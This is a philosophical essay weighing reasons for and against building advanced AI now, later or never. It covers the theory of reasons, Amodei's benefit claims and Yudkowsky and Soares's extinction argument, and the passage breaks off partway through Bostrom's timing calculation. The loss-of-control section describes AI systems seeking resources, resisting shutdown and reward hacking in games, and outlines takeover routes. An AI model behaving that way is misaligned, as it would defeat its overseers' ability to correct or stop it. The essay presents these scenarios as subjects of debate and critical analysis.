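# Is There a Decisive Balance of Reasons For or Against Creating Advanced AI?

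## What would make the balance of reasons decisive?

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive work, including systems far beyond the best humans, which many writers call superintelligence. Whether people should create it is a question for practical philosophy, the part of philosophy concerned with what to do. Many optimists and pessimists agree that such systems could cure diseases and end poverty, and that they could also kill everyone. Optimists nevertheless conclude that the reasons favour building advanced AI soon, while pessimists conclude that they favour a ban or a long delay.

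There are more than two options for advanced AI. People could build it now, build it later, build it only in some restricted form, or never build it. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, sets out several positions on pace alone: pause until researchers understand the risks better, continue with a focus on safety, or speed up to get the benefits sooner. Someone could therefore oppose speeding up without wanting a pause.

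Suppose that humanity could choose as one body between building advanced AI now, building it in twenty years and never building it. In reality it can't, and a single company's reasons may differ from humanity's. Two reasons favour building. Advanced AI might find medicines for people who will otherwise die, and it might bring growth that lifts generations out of poverty. Two reasons count against building. Humanity might lose control of the systems and go extinct, and a government might use them to set up a lasting, repressive dictatorship. Call these four reasons cures, growth, loss of control and dictatorship.

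### Reasons and their weights

In philosophy, a reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Lord and Maguire's collection *Weighing Reasons* stresses that reasons also have weight, meaning that they count to some degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives the example of Sarah, who has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, her promise outweighs her tiredness, but her tiredness is still a reason to stay. Philosophers call reasons that can be outweighed in this way "pro tanto" reasons. This matters for AI because a pessimist can give full weight to the deaths that AI-developed cures would have prevented and still conclude that nobody should build advanced AI.

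Joseph Raz took reasons to be facts, while Derek Parfit, whose vocabulary much of the later literature uses, preferred to say that facts give people reasons, as Broome explains in *Giving reasons and given reasons*. This difference matters little to the AI dispute. Double counting is a more serious problem. In Cullity's chapter *Weighing Reasons*, a man takes his wife to hospital because she has gone into labour, the hospital is a safe place to give birth, and she relies on him for transport. All three statements are true, but it would be a mistake to add up their weights, since they all get their force from the same source. Likewise, "AI will speed up medical research", "AI will find new drugs" and "AI will save lives" describe the same reason in three ways, so the length of a list of pros or cons shows very little about the strength of the case.

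Cullity's argument depends on two definitions from Parfit. The reasons for an option are *sufficient* when no other option has stronger support overall, and *decisive* when that option has the strongest support. One ought to choose an option if the reasons for it are decisive, and may choose it if they are merely sufficient.

On these definitions, the balance of reasons can be decisive even when one side is only slightly stronger. In Cullity's example, a computer costs $20 less at one of two equally reliable shops, and that small difference settles where to buy it. So a person who thinks the case for waiting is only slightly better than the case for building now may still hold that the balance is decisive. A person can also take the dangers very seriously without thinking the balance is decisive.

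### Rather than what?

When there are more than two options, each is compared with every alternative in turn. On the principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia treats as standard, an option is permissible if and only if no alternative has reasons that outweigh the reasons for that option. An option is required when it is the only permissible one.

A consideration may also be a reason for an action relative to one set of alternatives and no reason for it relative to another. Snedegar defends this contrastive view of reasons in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*. A review of his later book, *Contrastive Reasons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example. If I am about to lose my job, that is plainly a reason to leave my savings alone rather than waste them on drink, but much less plainly a reason to leave them alone rather than spend them on learning new skills.

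The AI example behaves in the same way. The weights below are invented, and serve only to make the structure visible.

| Contest | Reasons for the first option | Reasons for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Now, or in twenty years | cures 30, growth 5 | loss of control 50, dictatorship 0 |
| In twenty years, or never | cures 10, growth 40 | loss of control 15, dictatorship 20 |
| Now, or never | cures 40, growth 45 | loss of control 65, dictatorship 20 |

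Cures are a strong reason to build advanced AI now rather than in twenty years, because many people alive today would die during the wait. Economic growth matters little to that choice, since later generations would be rich either way, but it is a strong reason to build AI at some time rather than never. The figures for loss of control are based on the assumption that twenty years of research would remove most of the danger. The risk of dictatorship doesn't favor either date, on the assumption that a tyrant could use the technology as well in 2046 as today.

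Building in twenty years beats building now by 50 to 35, and beats never building by the same margin. It is the only option that loses to neither of the others, so the balance of reasons is decisive in its favour. But building now and never building tie at 85 to 85, so someone who considers only those two options will find the same reasons evenly balanced.

Frances Kamm's café case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, shows the same effect without AI. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You could save the child and suffer severe burns, keep your promise, or stand and watch. If the rescue were the only alternative, the burns would make it permissible to stand by. But if you can also go to the café, standing by is wrong, because you would avoid the burns either way and so they give you no reason to stand by rather than meet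 your friend. An option that is permissible when there is one alternative can therefore become wrong when another is added, even if the reason for preferring the new alternative is rather modest.

Neither case proves the contrastive view. A critic can reproduce the AI table by giving each reason a fixed weight for each option (for example, cures get 40 for building now, 10 for building later and 0 for never building) and subtracting one option's weight from another's. On either account, anyone who offers a reason for or against building advanced AI should state the alternative they have in mind.

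The options also need to be specific enough. "Build in twenty years" could mean twenty years of hard work on control or twenty years of doing nothing. Philosophers illustrate this difficulty with Professor Procrastinate, who has good reason to accept an invitation to review a book and finish the review, but who will predictably never finish it if he accepts. Suppose that humanity would similarly waste the twenty years. Loss of control is then no reason to build later rather than now, and building later loses to building now by 35 to 0 and to never building by 85 to 50. The fact that the years would be wasted is an undercutter, which removes or weakens the force of a reason without being a reason for the other side. It is disputed whether one's own predictable failure should count in this way. One could answer that humanity can still wait and do the work, and that this is still the best option.

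### Requiring and justifying

So far each reason has had a single weight in each contest, but Joshua Gert argued that each has two. A reason's *requiring* weight is its power to make an option mandatory by making the alternatives wrong. Its *justifying* weight is its power to make an option permissible. In *The Weight of Reasons*, Tucker explains how to measure each, using the choice between spending money on a dinner out and giving it to a charity that feeds hungry children. The dinner would still be permissible if the money could feed up to perhaps five children, but it would not be required if the money could feed even one. Your enjoyment of the dinner therefore has more justifying weight than requiring weight.

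Tucker (2022) points out in *Weighing Reasons Against* that the usual picture of a single two-pan scale assumes that all reasons justify and require in the same proportion, so it cannot represent reasons that differ in this respect. Without that assumption, an option is permissible if and only if its justifying weight is at least as great as the requiring weight of each alternative.

This affects the choice between building now and building in twenty years. Cures are partly a matter of self-interest for people now alive, so suppose cures have a justifying weight of 60 and keep their requiring weight of 30, while each of the other reasons has equal amounts of both. Building now is permissible because its 65 units of justifying weight (60 for cures and 5 for growth) exceed the 50 units of requiring weight that loss of control gives to waiting. Waiting is also permissible, because its 50 units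 of justifying weight exceed the 35 units of requiring weight for building now. Waiting is therefore no longer mandatory, as it was when the same reasons were weighed on a single scale, but it may still be the better choice. Daniel Muñoz ranks options by their requiring weight, which puts waiting ahead by 50 to 35.

Tucker's two questions also apply here. How dangerous could building advanced AI now be and still be permissible, and how dangerous could it be and still be required? The answers may be far apart, and much of the apparent disagreement about AI could come from one side answering the first question while the other answers the second.

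It is less clear that the distinction helps someone who wants to build now. The standard examples concern what a person may keep for herself instead of giving to others, but building advanced AI also endangers other people, including some who never agreed to it and some who are not yet born. In *Conflicting reasons* (2016), Parfit holds that we often have sufficient self-interested reasons to do what would make things go worse, but that impartial moral reasons decisively outweigh many self-interested ones. The extra 30 units of justification for cures would need a separate argument.

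Some philosophers reject the distinction. Berker, in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits*, argues that it is "not in good standing" and that attempts to motivate it with a pair of parallel definitions fail. Sergio Tenenbaum worries that it would let people switch between options arbitrarily. Cullity thinks that the single scale may survive. Someone who wants a relaxing afternoon and chooses the hammock over a more enjoyable bike ride seems to do nothing wrong, but a defender of the single scale can say that the choice is mildly irrational. That reply is easier to accept about a hammock than about a choice on which everyone's life depends, where even a mild mistake would have enormous consequences.

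Raz denied that one ought always to act on the balance of reasons. Some reasons, which he called exclusionary, are reasons not to act on other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann has until midnight to decide on an investment and judges that she is too tired and upset to decide well. She therefore has a reason not to act on her view of the investment's merits that evening, whether or not the investment is good. In another example, a soldier ought to obey a faulty order because his commander has legitimate authority. A binding treaty against advanced AI might affect a company in the same way. Cures would still be a genuine reason to build it, but the company would not be permitted to act on that reason. Critics of Raz, including Ruth Chang, consider it a fault in his theory that what one ought to do can differ from what the balance of reasons supports. Even if Raz is right, one would still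 have to show that some authority has the standing to exclude reasons as weighty as these.

### Four ways to have no decisive balance

The simplest way for the balance to be indecisive is a tie, as between "now" and "never" in the table. Exact ties are rare and easily broken. If two reasons weigh 5 units each and one rises to 5.001, they no longer tie. Reasons as large and varied as those about advanced AI are very unlikely to balance exactly, so anyone who calls the two sides "evenly matched" probably means something other than an exact tie.

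Both options may be permissible although the reasons are unequal. That was the outcome when cures had more power to justify than to require.

The options may also not be precisely comparable. Cullity describes a choice between two restaurants and a concert. He has more reason to go to Angela's than to Bernie's, but no more reason to go to the concert than to Bernie's, or to Angela's than to the concert. His reasons for the concert can't exactly equal his reasons for either restaurant, because they would then be weaker than his reasons for Angela's or stronger than his reasons for Bernie's. Chang proposes that such options are "on a par", a relation of rough equality that small improvements don't normally upset. Lives saved by cures and the survival of later generations might be related in this way. If so, one more curable disease would still leave building now neither better nor worse than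 never building.

Alternatively, there may be an answer that nobody can yet know. We may not know relevant facts, such as whether anyone can keep a superintelligent system under control, or we may not know how much weight each reason carries. Cullity cites a view of the second kind from Donald Regan, who holds that when two options are hard to compare, either one is better or they are equal, but we cannot know which.

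These four conditions feel much alike to the person choosing, but two tests help to tell them apart. The options were tied if a slight improvement to one would settle the choice, and the problem was ignorance if more information would settle it. Cullity doubts that his own hesitation comes from ignorance, since he could learn everything about the restaurants and the concert and still be unable to rank them. If neither an improvement nor information would help, the options may be hard to compare, or both may be permissible, in which case one can still be better than the other. Ignorance about how much the reasons weigh is harder to identify, because it could remain after every discovery about AI and would then look just like incomparability.

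These differences matter a great deal for policy. If we lack a decisive answer because we know too little, research is worthwhile. But if both options are permissible, we are free to choose either, and more research may not change that.

### What the facts support and what the evidence supports

The meaning of "decisive" is less clear when we don't know all the relevant facts. Parfit (2001) describes a dangerous treatment that would save your life, although you don't know that it would. The facts give you most reason to take the treatment, but your evidence supports refusing it, so taking it would be irrational.

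Parfit later distinguished several senses of "wrong" to deal with such cases, in a passage quoted in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would be wrong if we believed what the available evidence gives us decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true. The *belief-relative* sense depends on what the agent actually believes, however foolish. Parfit warned that people who don't distinguish these senses "may needlessly disagree".

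Suppose we use the single scale again, and today's methods are already good enough to keep advanced AI under control, though no one knows this. Loss of control then gives no fact-relative reason to wait. Building now beats building later by 35 to 0 and never building by 85 to 20, so the fact-relative balance is decisive for building now. But the evidence still points to a serious danger, so the evidence-relative balance is decisive for waiting, by 50 to 35. An optimist who says that building now would turn out well and a pessimist who says it would be reckless could therefore both be right.

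Ignorance of the facts doesn't rule out a decisive answer about what to do. Cullity borrows a case from Frank Jackson in which a doctor has three drugs. Drug A will partly cure her patient. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. She should give drug A, even though she knows it isn't the best drug.

Waiting twenty years to build advanced AI might resemble choosing drug A. Suppose that controlling advanced AI is either already possible or will never be possible. People who knew which of these was true would build at once or not at all. For people who don't know, the evidence could still support a delay, provided that they would learn the answer in that time and would not build if control turned out to be impossible.

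Cullity says that when people deliberate they chiefly want to know what the facts support, and that they fall back on the evidence when they know too little. People know too little about advanced AI, so a verdict that anyone can act on has to be evidence-relative. But those who need that verdict know less about their options than the doctor, who knows what each drug might do and that exactly one of two will kill. If the evidence about AI is too thin to support even rough probabilities, people first need a rule for choosing without them.

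## What reasons are given on each side?

The real debate about advanced AI includes reasons beyond cures, growth, loss of control and dictatorship. Some optimists add that AI would protect people from other catastrophes, or that AI systems could have lives worth creating. Some pessimists add that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk, that people would lose their purpose, or that the AI systems might suffer.

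Each of these reasons depends on a premise, and refuting the premise undercuts the reason. For instance, if AI turned out to be useless against cancer, the case for building it would be weaker.

### Cures and longer lives

Dario Amodei makes the best-known case for the medical benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest, and he admits that companies like his can sound like propagandists when they talk about benefits. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at ten to a hundred times human speed, and can run experiments by directing robots or people.

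Amodei thinks that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that they take skill rather than luck. People could also have made many of them sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Many of these discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many gifted researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei concludes that AI could make them at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next fifty to a hundred years of medical progress into five or ten. He doubts that it could do a century's work in one year, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to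 wait for the results of others.

He expects this to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

All this assumes that medicine mainly lacks talent. One might reply that it mainly lacks time, since clinical trials take years. Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need a huge study to detect any effect. Very effective treatments move faster, as when regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. This is a good answer for cancer but a weaker one for ageing. To learn whether a drug lets people live to 150, researchers must either wait or find a measurable sign of ageing that predicts the result, and Amodei agrees that they don't yet have a reliable one. He also points out that life expectancy rose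 from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, though he says this was mostly because fewer children died. That makes it poor evidence that anyone can slow ageing in adults.

In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Matthew Barnett argues that the prospect of cures is a reason not to delay AI. Barnett, who later co-founded the AI start-up Mechanize, estimates that putting off major medical discoveries by a decade could contribute to the early deaths of around a billion people now alive. That looks high, since roughly 60 million people die each year, or about 600 million in a decade, and AI would not prevent all of those deaths. But even a third of Barnett's figure would exceed the deaths in both world wars. If Amodei is right about medicine, anyone who favours a long delay has to accept loss of life on that scale.

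Pessimists can reply that cures won't help people if AI kills them first. How much risk of death is worth taking for a longer life depends on the odds, which Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate. Pessimists can also ask whether medicine needs advanced AI at all. Amodei's own proof of principle is AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If specialised tools could supply most of the cures, the prospect of cures would be a reason to build those tools, but little reason to build anything more dangerous. Amodei thinks specialised tools could not do this, because the great gain in speed comes from a system that does everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and choosing experiments. Nobody knows how many of the cures specialised tools could supply, and the strength of this reason for building advanced AI depends heavily on that.

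### Growth and protection from other disasters

Amodei notes that yearly output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20 per cent a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century. He thinks that 20 per cent growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present output per person in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 would become about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so reaching it would take about ten years, not five, and population growth would make it take longer.

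He is less confident about growth than about cures. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. But corruption and weak institutions keep many countries poor, and he doubts that an AI could plan an economy or that governments should let it try. He concedes that automation could make development harder for countries that haven't yet industrialised. So the case for growth depends on governments acting on good advice and on the owners of the AI systems sharing the gains.

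*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 paper from Stellenbosch University in South Africa, questions the benefits more broadly. It argues that bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have mental abilities suited to their lives and can't be ranked on a single scale, so calling a machine more intelligent than people doesn't specify what it would be good at. A machine with every mental ability at its maximum might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take so long that the answer came too late. A more limited machine would be easier to build but might lack the ability that a problem requires. Problems such as climate change and poverty are hard partly because a great many people, each pursuing short-term interests, would have to change their behaviour. A solution would have to bring about that change in a way that was morally acceptable,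 affordable and quick.

The paper's strongest point is the one about behaviour. A superintelligent adviser could tell governments to cut emissions, but they have had that advice for decades. The point weakens the case for cures much less because, as Amodei observes, people generally use effective medicines once they exist. The paper's technical doubts are less convincing now, since they rest on the failings of systems from 2024 and earlier, and later systems have overcome many of those failings.

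The paper also warns that the energy used to pursue superintelligence could worsen climate change to the point of extinction. Current figures make that hard to believe. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and several times as much would still be a modest part of the climate problem. Despite its broader title, the paper mainly opposes the proposal, which it attributes to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, to accelerate AI now and let AI repair the climate afterwards. It grants that human-level AI could be valuable enough to justify some risk.

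Some optimists argue that AI would protect people from other disasters. Each year of waiting leaves people exposed to pandemics and nuclear war, whereas much of the danger of losing control of AI comes when somebody first builds a powerful enough system. If humanity must face that danger eventually, waiting adds the other dangers to it.

This argument requires that AI remove more danger than it brings. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that over the next century engineered pandemics had a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. He put the chance for AI whose goals conflict with ours at 1 in 10. If those guesses are roughly right, AI would have to be a good deal safer than Ord expected for its protection to outweigh its risk. AI could also make some of the other disasters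 more likely, since a system that can help design a vaccine may also be able to help design a virus. Quartz reported that Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), includes bioterrorism among the dangers it covers.

### Loss of control

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They say engineers grow modern AI systems rather than design them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody understands what most of those numbers do.

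Training a system to behave well also doesn't make it want what its trainers want. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had many children, yet their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Likewise, an AI system would end up wanting strange things that happened to go along with high scores in training. Very few such aims are best served by a world with people in it, because people use resources and might build a rival system, and a superintelligence would win a conflict with them.

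Engineers ordinarily learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they would get only one try with an AI strong enough to kill everyone. Engineers could test their methods on weaker systems, but would then have to rely on those methods for the dangerous one. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they consider the disaster very likely and are not recommending precaution against a remote danger.

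The academic versions of this argument are more guarded. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) starts from the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. A system whose only goal was to prove theorems could still use money to hire assistants or buy computing power, and it couldn't prove anything after it was switched off, so it would have reason to acquire resources and resist being shut down. Such a system might gain power because it was far better than people at useful tasks, because it existed in a vast number of cooperating copies, or because people gave it power voluntarily, for example if an army let it control drones.

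Engineers may find it hard to give an AI system the goals they intend, partly because they may reward the wrong thing. One system trained to win a boat-racing game was rewarded for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A system may also learn a goal that fits only the situations it was trained in. In another experiment, a system learned to pick up shields that protected it from monsters, and it kept collecting them in places where there were no monsters. These small failures in simple games don't show that a more capable system would seek power, but they do show that a system can score well in training while pursuing a goal nobody intended.

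Philosophers have disputed most steps of the argument. Müller and Cannon hold that a system with general intelligence would reflect on its own goals and seek ethical coherence, so it wouldn't keep an arbitrary and monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many intelligent people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart. Goertzel's objection is harder to answer. Engineers do not pick goals at random from all possible goals, so it matters little that most possible goals would be dangerous. The risk depends on which goals their methods will produce, and neither side has said much about that. Drexler argues that people could build advanced AI that has no goals of its own. But Carlsmith points out that goals are useful for carrying out complex tasks, so companies have an incentive to build systems that have them.

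The argument also needs AI to become far more capable than people. David Chalmers's reason for expecting this is a "proportionality thesis", the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Each generation of AI could then design a better one. But the thesis is meaningless if we can say only that one system is more intelligent than another, not how many times more. Even if it is meaningful, each gain in intelligence might add less to design capacity than the gain before. Bales and colleagues think the thesis is less outlandish than it sounds, because it only has to hold for long enough to take AI well past the human level.

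They conclude that these questions are unsettled. That counts against Yudkowsky and Soares, who can expect extinction with high probability only if every step of their argument is probable. But it gives little support to building advanced AI soon. Carlsmith estimated in 2022 that an AI catastrophe by 2070 was more than 10 per cent likely, and a chance of that size is a strong reason against building even if the catastrophe will probably not happen.

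### Power in a few hands

Even if AI can be controlled, it could help dictators stay in power. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, and on workers whose taxes pay for the state. If AI systems did all of this work, a dictator would no longer need his people's cooperation, and they would have little means of removing him. This reason depends on the premise that AI would help rulers more than it would help those who resist them.

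Amodei largely accepts the worry. He sees no strong reason to believe AI will favour democracy and peace as he thinks it will favour health, and he expects it to make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He proposes that a coalition of democracies get powerful AI first, keep advanced chips from its adversaries, build a clear military lead, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join. He also hopes dissidents could have AI advisers that dictators could not block.

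But this remedy gives a small number of governments and companies the same advantage that makes AI dangerous in the hands of a dictator, and they would have to use it well for as long as it lasted. Amodei says his plan calls for "extraordinarily wise decisions". People who doubt that governments will make such decisions have a reason not to build advanced AI, and that reason would remain however much progress was made in controlling it.

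### Risk without consent

Some opponents of advanced AI object that a few companies are risking everyone's lives when hardly anyone has agreed to it. They reason that this is like operating on a competent adult who refuses, which a surgeon may not do even if the operation would probably do the patient good. Unlike the worry about loss of control, this objection could hold even if the expected benefits were larger than the expected harms, since good odds don't entitle anyone to risk other people's lives without their consent.

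But not every risk can require the consent of everyone exposed to it, or nobody could drive a car or fly a plane over a town. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who writes about risk, proposed instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also gain from a world with ambulances and delivery vans. AI development would meet this condition only if the people at risk could expect a fair share of the benefits, and at present nothing guarantees them one.

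Optimists can reasonably reply that if people delay advanced AI, patients who might have lived will die, and those patients didn't consent to the delay either. Unanimous agreement is impossible because some people will lose out whatever humanity does. A defender of the consent objection has to say that imposing a risk of death is worse than withholding a possible cure. Many people believe something like this about ordinary cases. For example, doctors may not test a dangerous drug on unwilling strangers, however many patients are waiting for it. It is less clear that the distinction holds when hundreds of millions of patients are waiting.

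If the objection works, it helps answer a question that Gert's distinction between requiring and justifying weight left open. Cures might justify a patient in accepting a large risk for a longer life, but they would not justify imposing that risk on others. People could consent to the risk, though, through elections or treaties. A Future of Life Institute statement published in October 2025 calls for a ban on superintelligence until, among other things, the public strongly supports building it.

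### What people would have left to do

Some critics fear that even if everything went well, human lives would lose their point once AI systems did all the work better than people can. Amodei replies that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming and playing video games even though others are far better at both, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships with other people.

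This reply is convincing about achievement but less so about usefulness. A nurse doesn't need to be the world's best nurse to find her work meaningful, but she may need her patients to depend on her. The reason therefore holds only if many people need others to rely on them and wouldn't find a substitute. Friends and children would still rely on one another for some things. Retired people and the very rich often live well without paid work, but they live in a society where other people's work still matters, so the evidence doesn't settle what would happen if nobody's did.

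Amodei finds the question of income harder than that of meaning. He expects people to keep an economic role for a while because they will still do some tasks more cheaply than AI. He thinks this will end in the long run, and that the present economic system will then no longer make sense. He mentions a universal basic income as one part of an answer and admits that nobody has worked out the rest. People living on payments they had no power to demand would also be more vulnerable to a ruler who no longer needed them.

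### New minds

Some people see the prospect of AI systems that matter morally as a reason to build them, and others see it as a reason not to. Barnett thinks future AI systems are quite likely to be "moral patients", beings that count for their own sake. He appeals to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. He also appeals to preference utilitarianism, the view that it is good to satisfy preferences whoever has them. On either view, it would be arbitrary to ignore a mind because it runs on silicon, and a civilisation of AI systems might be worth as much as a human one.

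Barnett says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy. But he claims that if AI systems replaced us, civilisation would go on and could still contain a great deal of value, so the loss would be smaller than if an asteroid destroyed all intelligent life. Others are more relaxed about the prospect. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the AI training method reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe".

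Yudkowsky and Soares agree that artificial minds could matter and say they care about minds of every kind. But they reply in *If Anyone Builds It* that a hastily built superintelligence might not be conscious, and that even if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with flourishing minds. They argue that most possible minds place no value on the existence of different minds, so the first to gain overwhelming power would probably leave no room for the rest. In a parable by Soares, an AI converts whole galaxies into elaborate puppet shows with nobody to watch them. This reply is strong if their account of AI goals is right, but much weaker for someone who accepts Goertzel's point that we don't yet know what goals engineers' methods will produce.

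Another problem for Barnett is that even if these minds would matter, we may have no reason to create them. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. A mind that nobody creates loses nothing, so its possible happiness gives us no reason to create it. Even if we reject that view, the moral status of AI supports pressing on despite possible extinction only if replacing people could be acceptable, as a commenter on Barnett's post noticed. Barnett doesn't seem to want to say that it could be. His case for building soon is more persuasive when he rests it on cures.

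Barnett suspects that many of his opponents are biased in favour of humans. A survey of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common, gives some evidence against this. The respondents most worried about AI were more willing than the rest to believe that artificial minds could be enormously important. Another commenter reported that 22 per cent of respondents agreed, and 47 per cent disagreed, that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. Among those who ranked AI risk as a top priority, 37 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed.

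If AI systems can have good lives, they can presumably also have bad ones. In 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He thinks suffering requires at least consciousness, a sense of self, states that feel bad, and an inability to step back from those states and recognise them as the mind's own constructions. Engineers who could reliably leave out any one of these would prevent the suffering. But nobody has a dependable test for them in a machine, so people might cause suffering on a vast scale without noticing. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen told 80,000 Hours, which publishes research and interviews on global problems, that the stakes could be very high because software is so easy to copy.

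Metzinger's proposed moratorium might not stop advanced AI. If a system can be highly intelligent without being conscious, developers could build it without violating the moratorium. But a functionalist will doubt that developers could be sure a system wasn't conscious, and if they couldn't, the ban on knowingly risking consciousness would cover a great deal of AI research.

Mogensen describes an argument that a system may not need to be conscious to deserve moral concern. Anything that can be harmed or benefited deserves some moral concern, and on one influential theory, a being is harmed when its desires are frustrated. Perhaps a system could have desires without having any experiences, in which case what happened to it would matter. But if a desire is merely a motive to act, a company can also have desires, so the argument seems to extend moral concern too easily. Mogensen doesn't fully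 accept this simple version. He prefers to say that the desires that matter involve something like emotion, and he regards it as an open question whether emotions can be unconscious.

One reply to the worry about suffering is that people could design AI systems to be content, but this might conflict with keeping them under control. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, mentions the possibility of AI systems in continuous mental suffering and thinks it especially pressing if people physically prevent them from altering their own rewards and motives. But people worried about losing control want to avoid systems that could rewrite their own motives. Van Belle regards the question as extremely urgent, but thinks well-meaning developers shouldn't hold back too much, since less scrupulous ones will continue anyway.

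### Not yet, or not ever?

Many of these reasons bear more on when to build advanced AI than on whether to build it. The table gives each reason's main premise and what a delay would do.

| Reason | Main premise | Effect of a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cures | Medicine chiefly lacks talent, and specialised tools can't supply enough of it | Some people now alive die before the cures arrive |
| Growth | Governments and owners will let poor people share the gains | Poverty lasts longer, but later generations still benefit |
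| Protection from other disasters | AI removes more danger than it brings | The other dangers continue in the meantime |
| Value of new minds | AI systems would have good lives, and that is a reason to create them | The lives begin later, and may be better |
| Loss of control | AI would have harmful goals that people couldn't correct in time | The danger falls if research succeeds |
| Power in a few hands | AI helps rulers more than it helps those who resist them | The danger falls only if institutions improve |
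| Risk without consent | Expected benefits don't entitle anyone to endanger others | There is time to ask people |
| Loss of purpose | Many people need others to rely on them | People can prepare, but the problem remains |
| Suffering minds | AI systems could suffer without anyone noticing | The danger falls if the science of consciousness advances |

Loss of purpose is the only reason against building advanced AI that would clearly still apply if people delayed and used the time well. Someone could argue that concentration of power would still apply too, if no institution could ever be trusted with such a technology. The other objections are reasons to wait until some condition is met, though anyone who thinks the condition will never be met has a reason never to build.

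Yudkowsky and Soares hold this view, despite the title of their book. "We do think humanity should build artificial superintelligence someday", they write. They say they admire most technology, and they would regard a future permanently fixed in the values of present-day humans as a dystopia. They want people to understand AI far better before building it, and to "back off" for the foreseeable future. Amodei says that the risks are the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. All three want the world that advanced AI could bring, but they disagree about whether people can reach it at anything like the present speed.

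Barnett doubts that waiting would achieve what its supporters hope. A commenter argued that, even if AI systems will one day replace us, people should first learn how to build ones that are sociable and good at forming peaceful coalitions. Barnett answered that more time doesn't guarantee better AI, because people might spend it entrenching their own biases and the existing social order. He also expects that enforcing a pause would take surveillance and coercion far more burdensome than the controls on nuclear weapons. He would rather offer AI systems legal rights and a peaceful place in society, and restrain anyone, human or AI, who threatens violence. He concedes that a short pause of known length might do some good if people used it to improve how they build AI and it had no other drawbacks, but he thinks no real pause would meet those conditions.

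## What happens when gains and risks are put on one scale?

Cures and loss of control both affect how long people live, so one can try to compare them in years of life, as Bostrom (2026) does in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work helped make human extinction an academic subject, still thinks superintelligence could cause it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without an operation. The disease stands for ageing and the other ordinary causes of death. He prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe.

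Bostrom weighs the gains against the risks on the person-affecting view, so he counts only people who already exist. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether AI systems matter morally.

### Launch now or never

Suppose that people must launch superintelligence today or never. Bostrom assumes that without it, people now alive would live another 40 years on average, since the median person is a little over 30 and life expectancy is about 73. He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

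Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives each person an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years of life, and never launching gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

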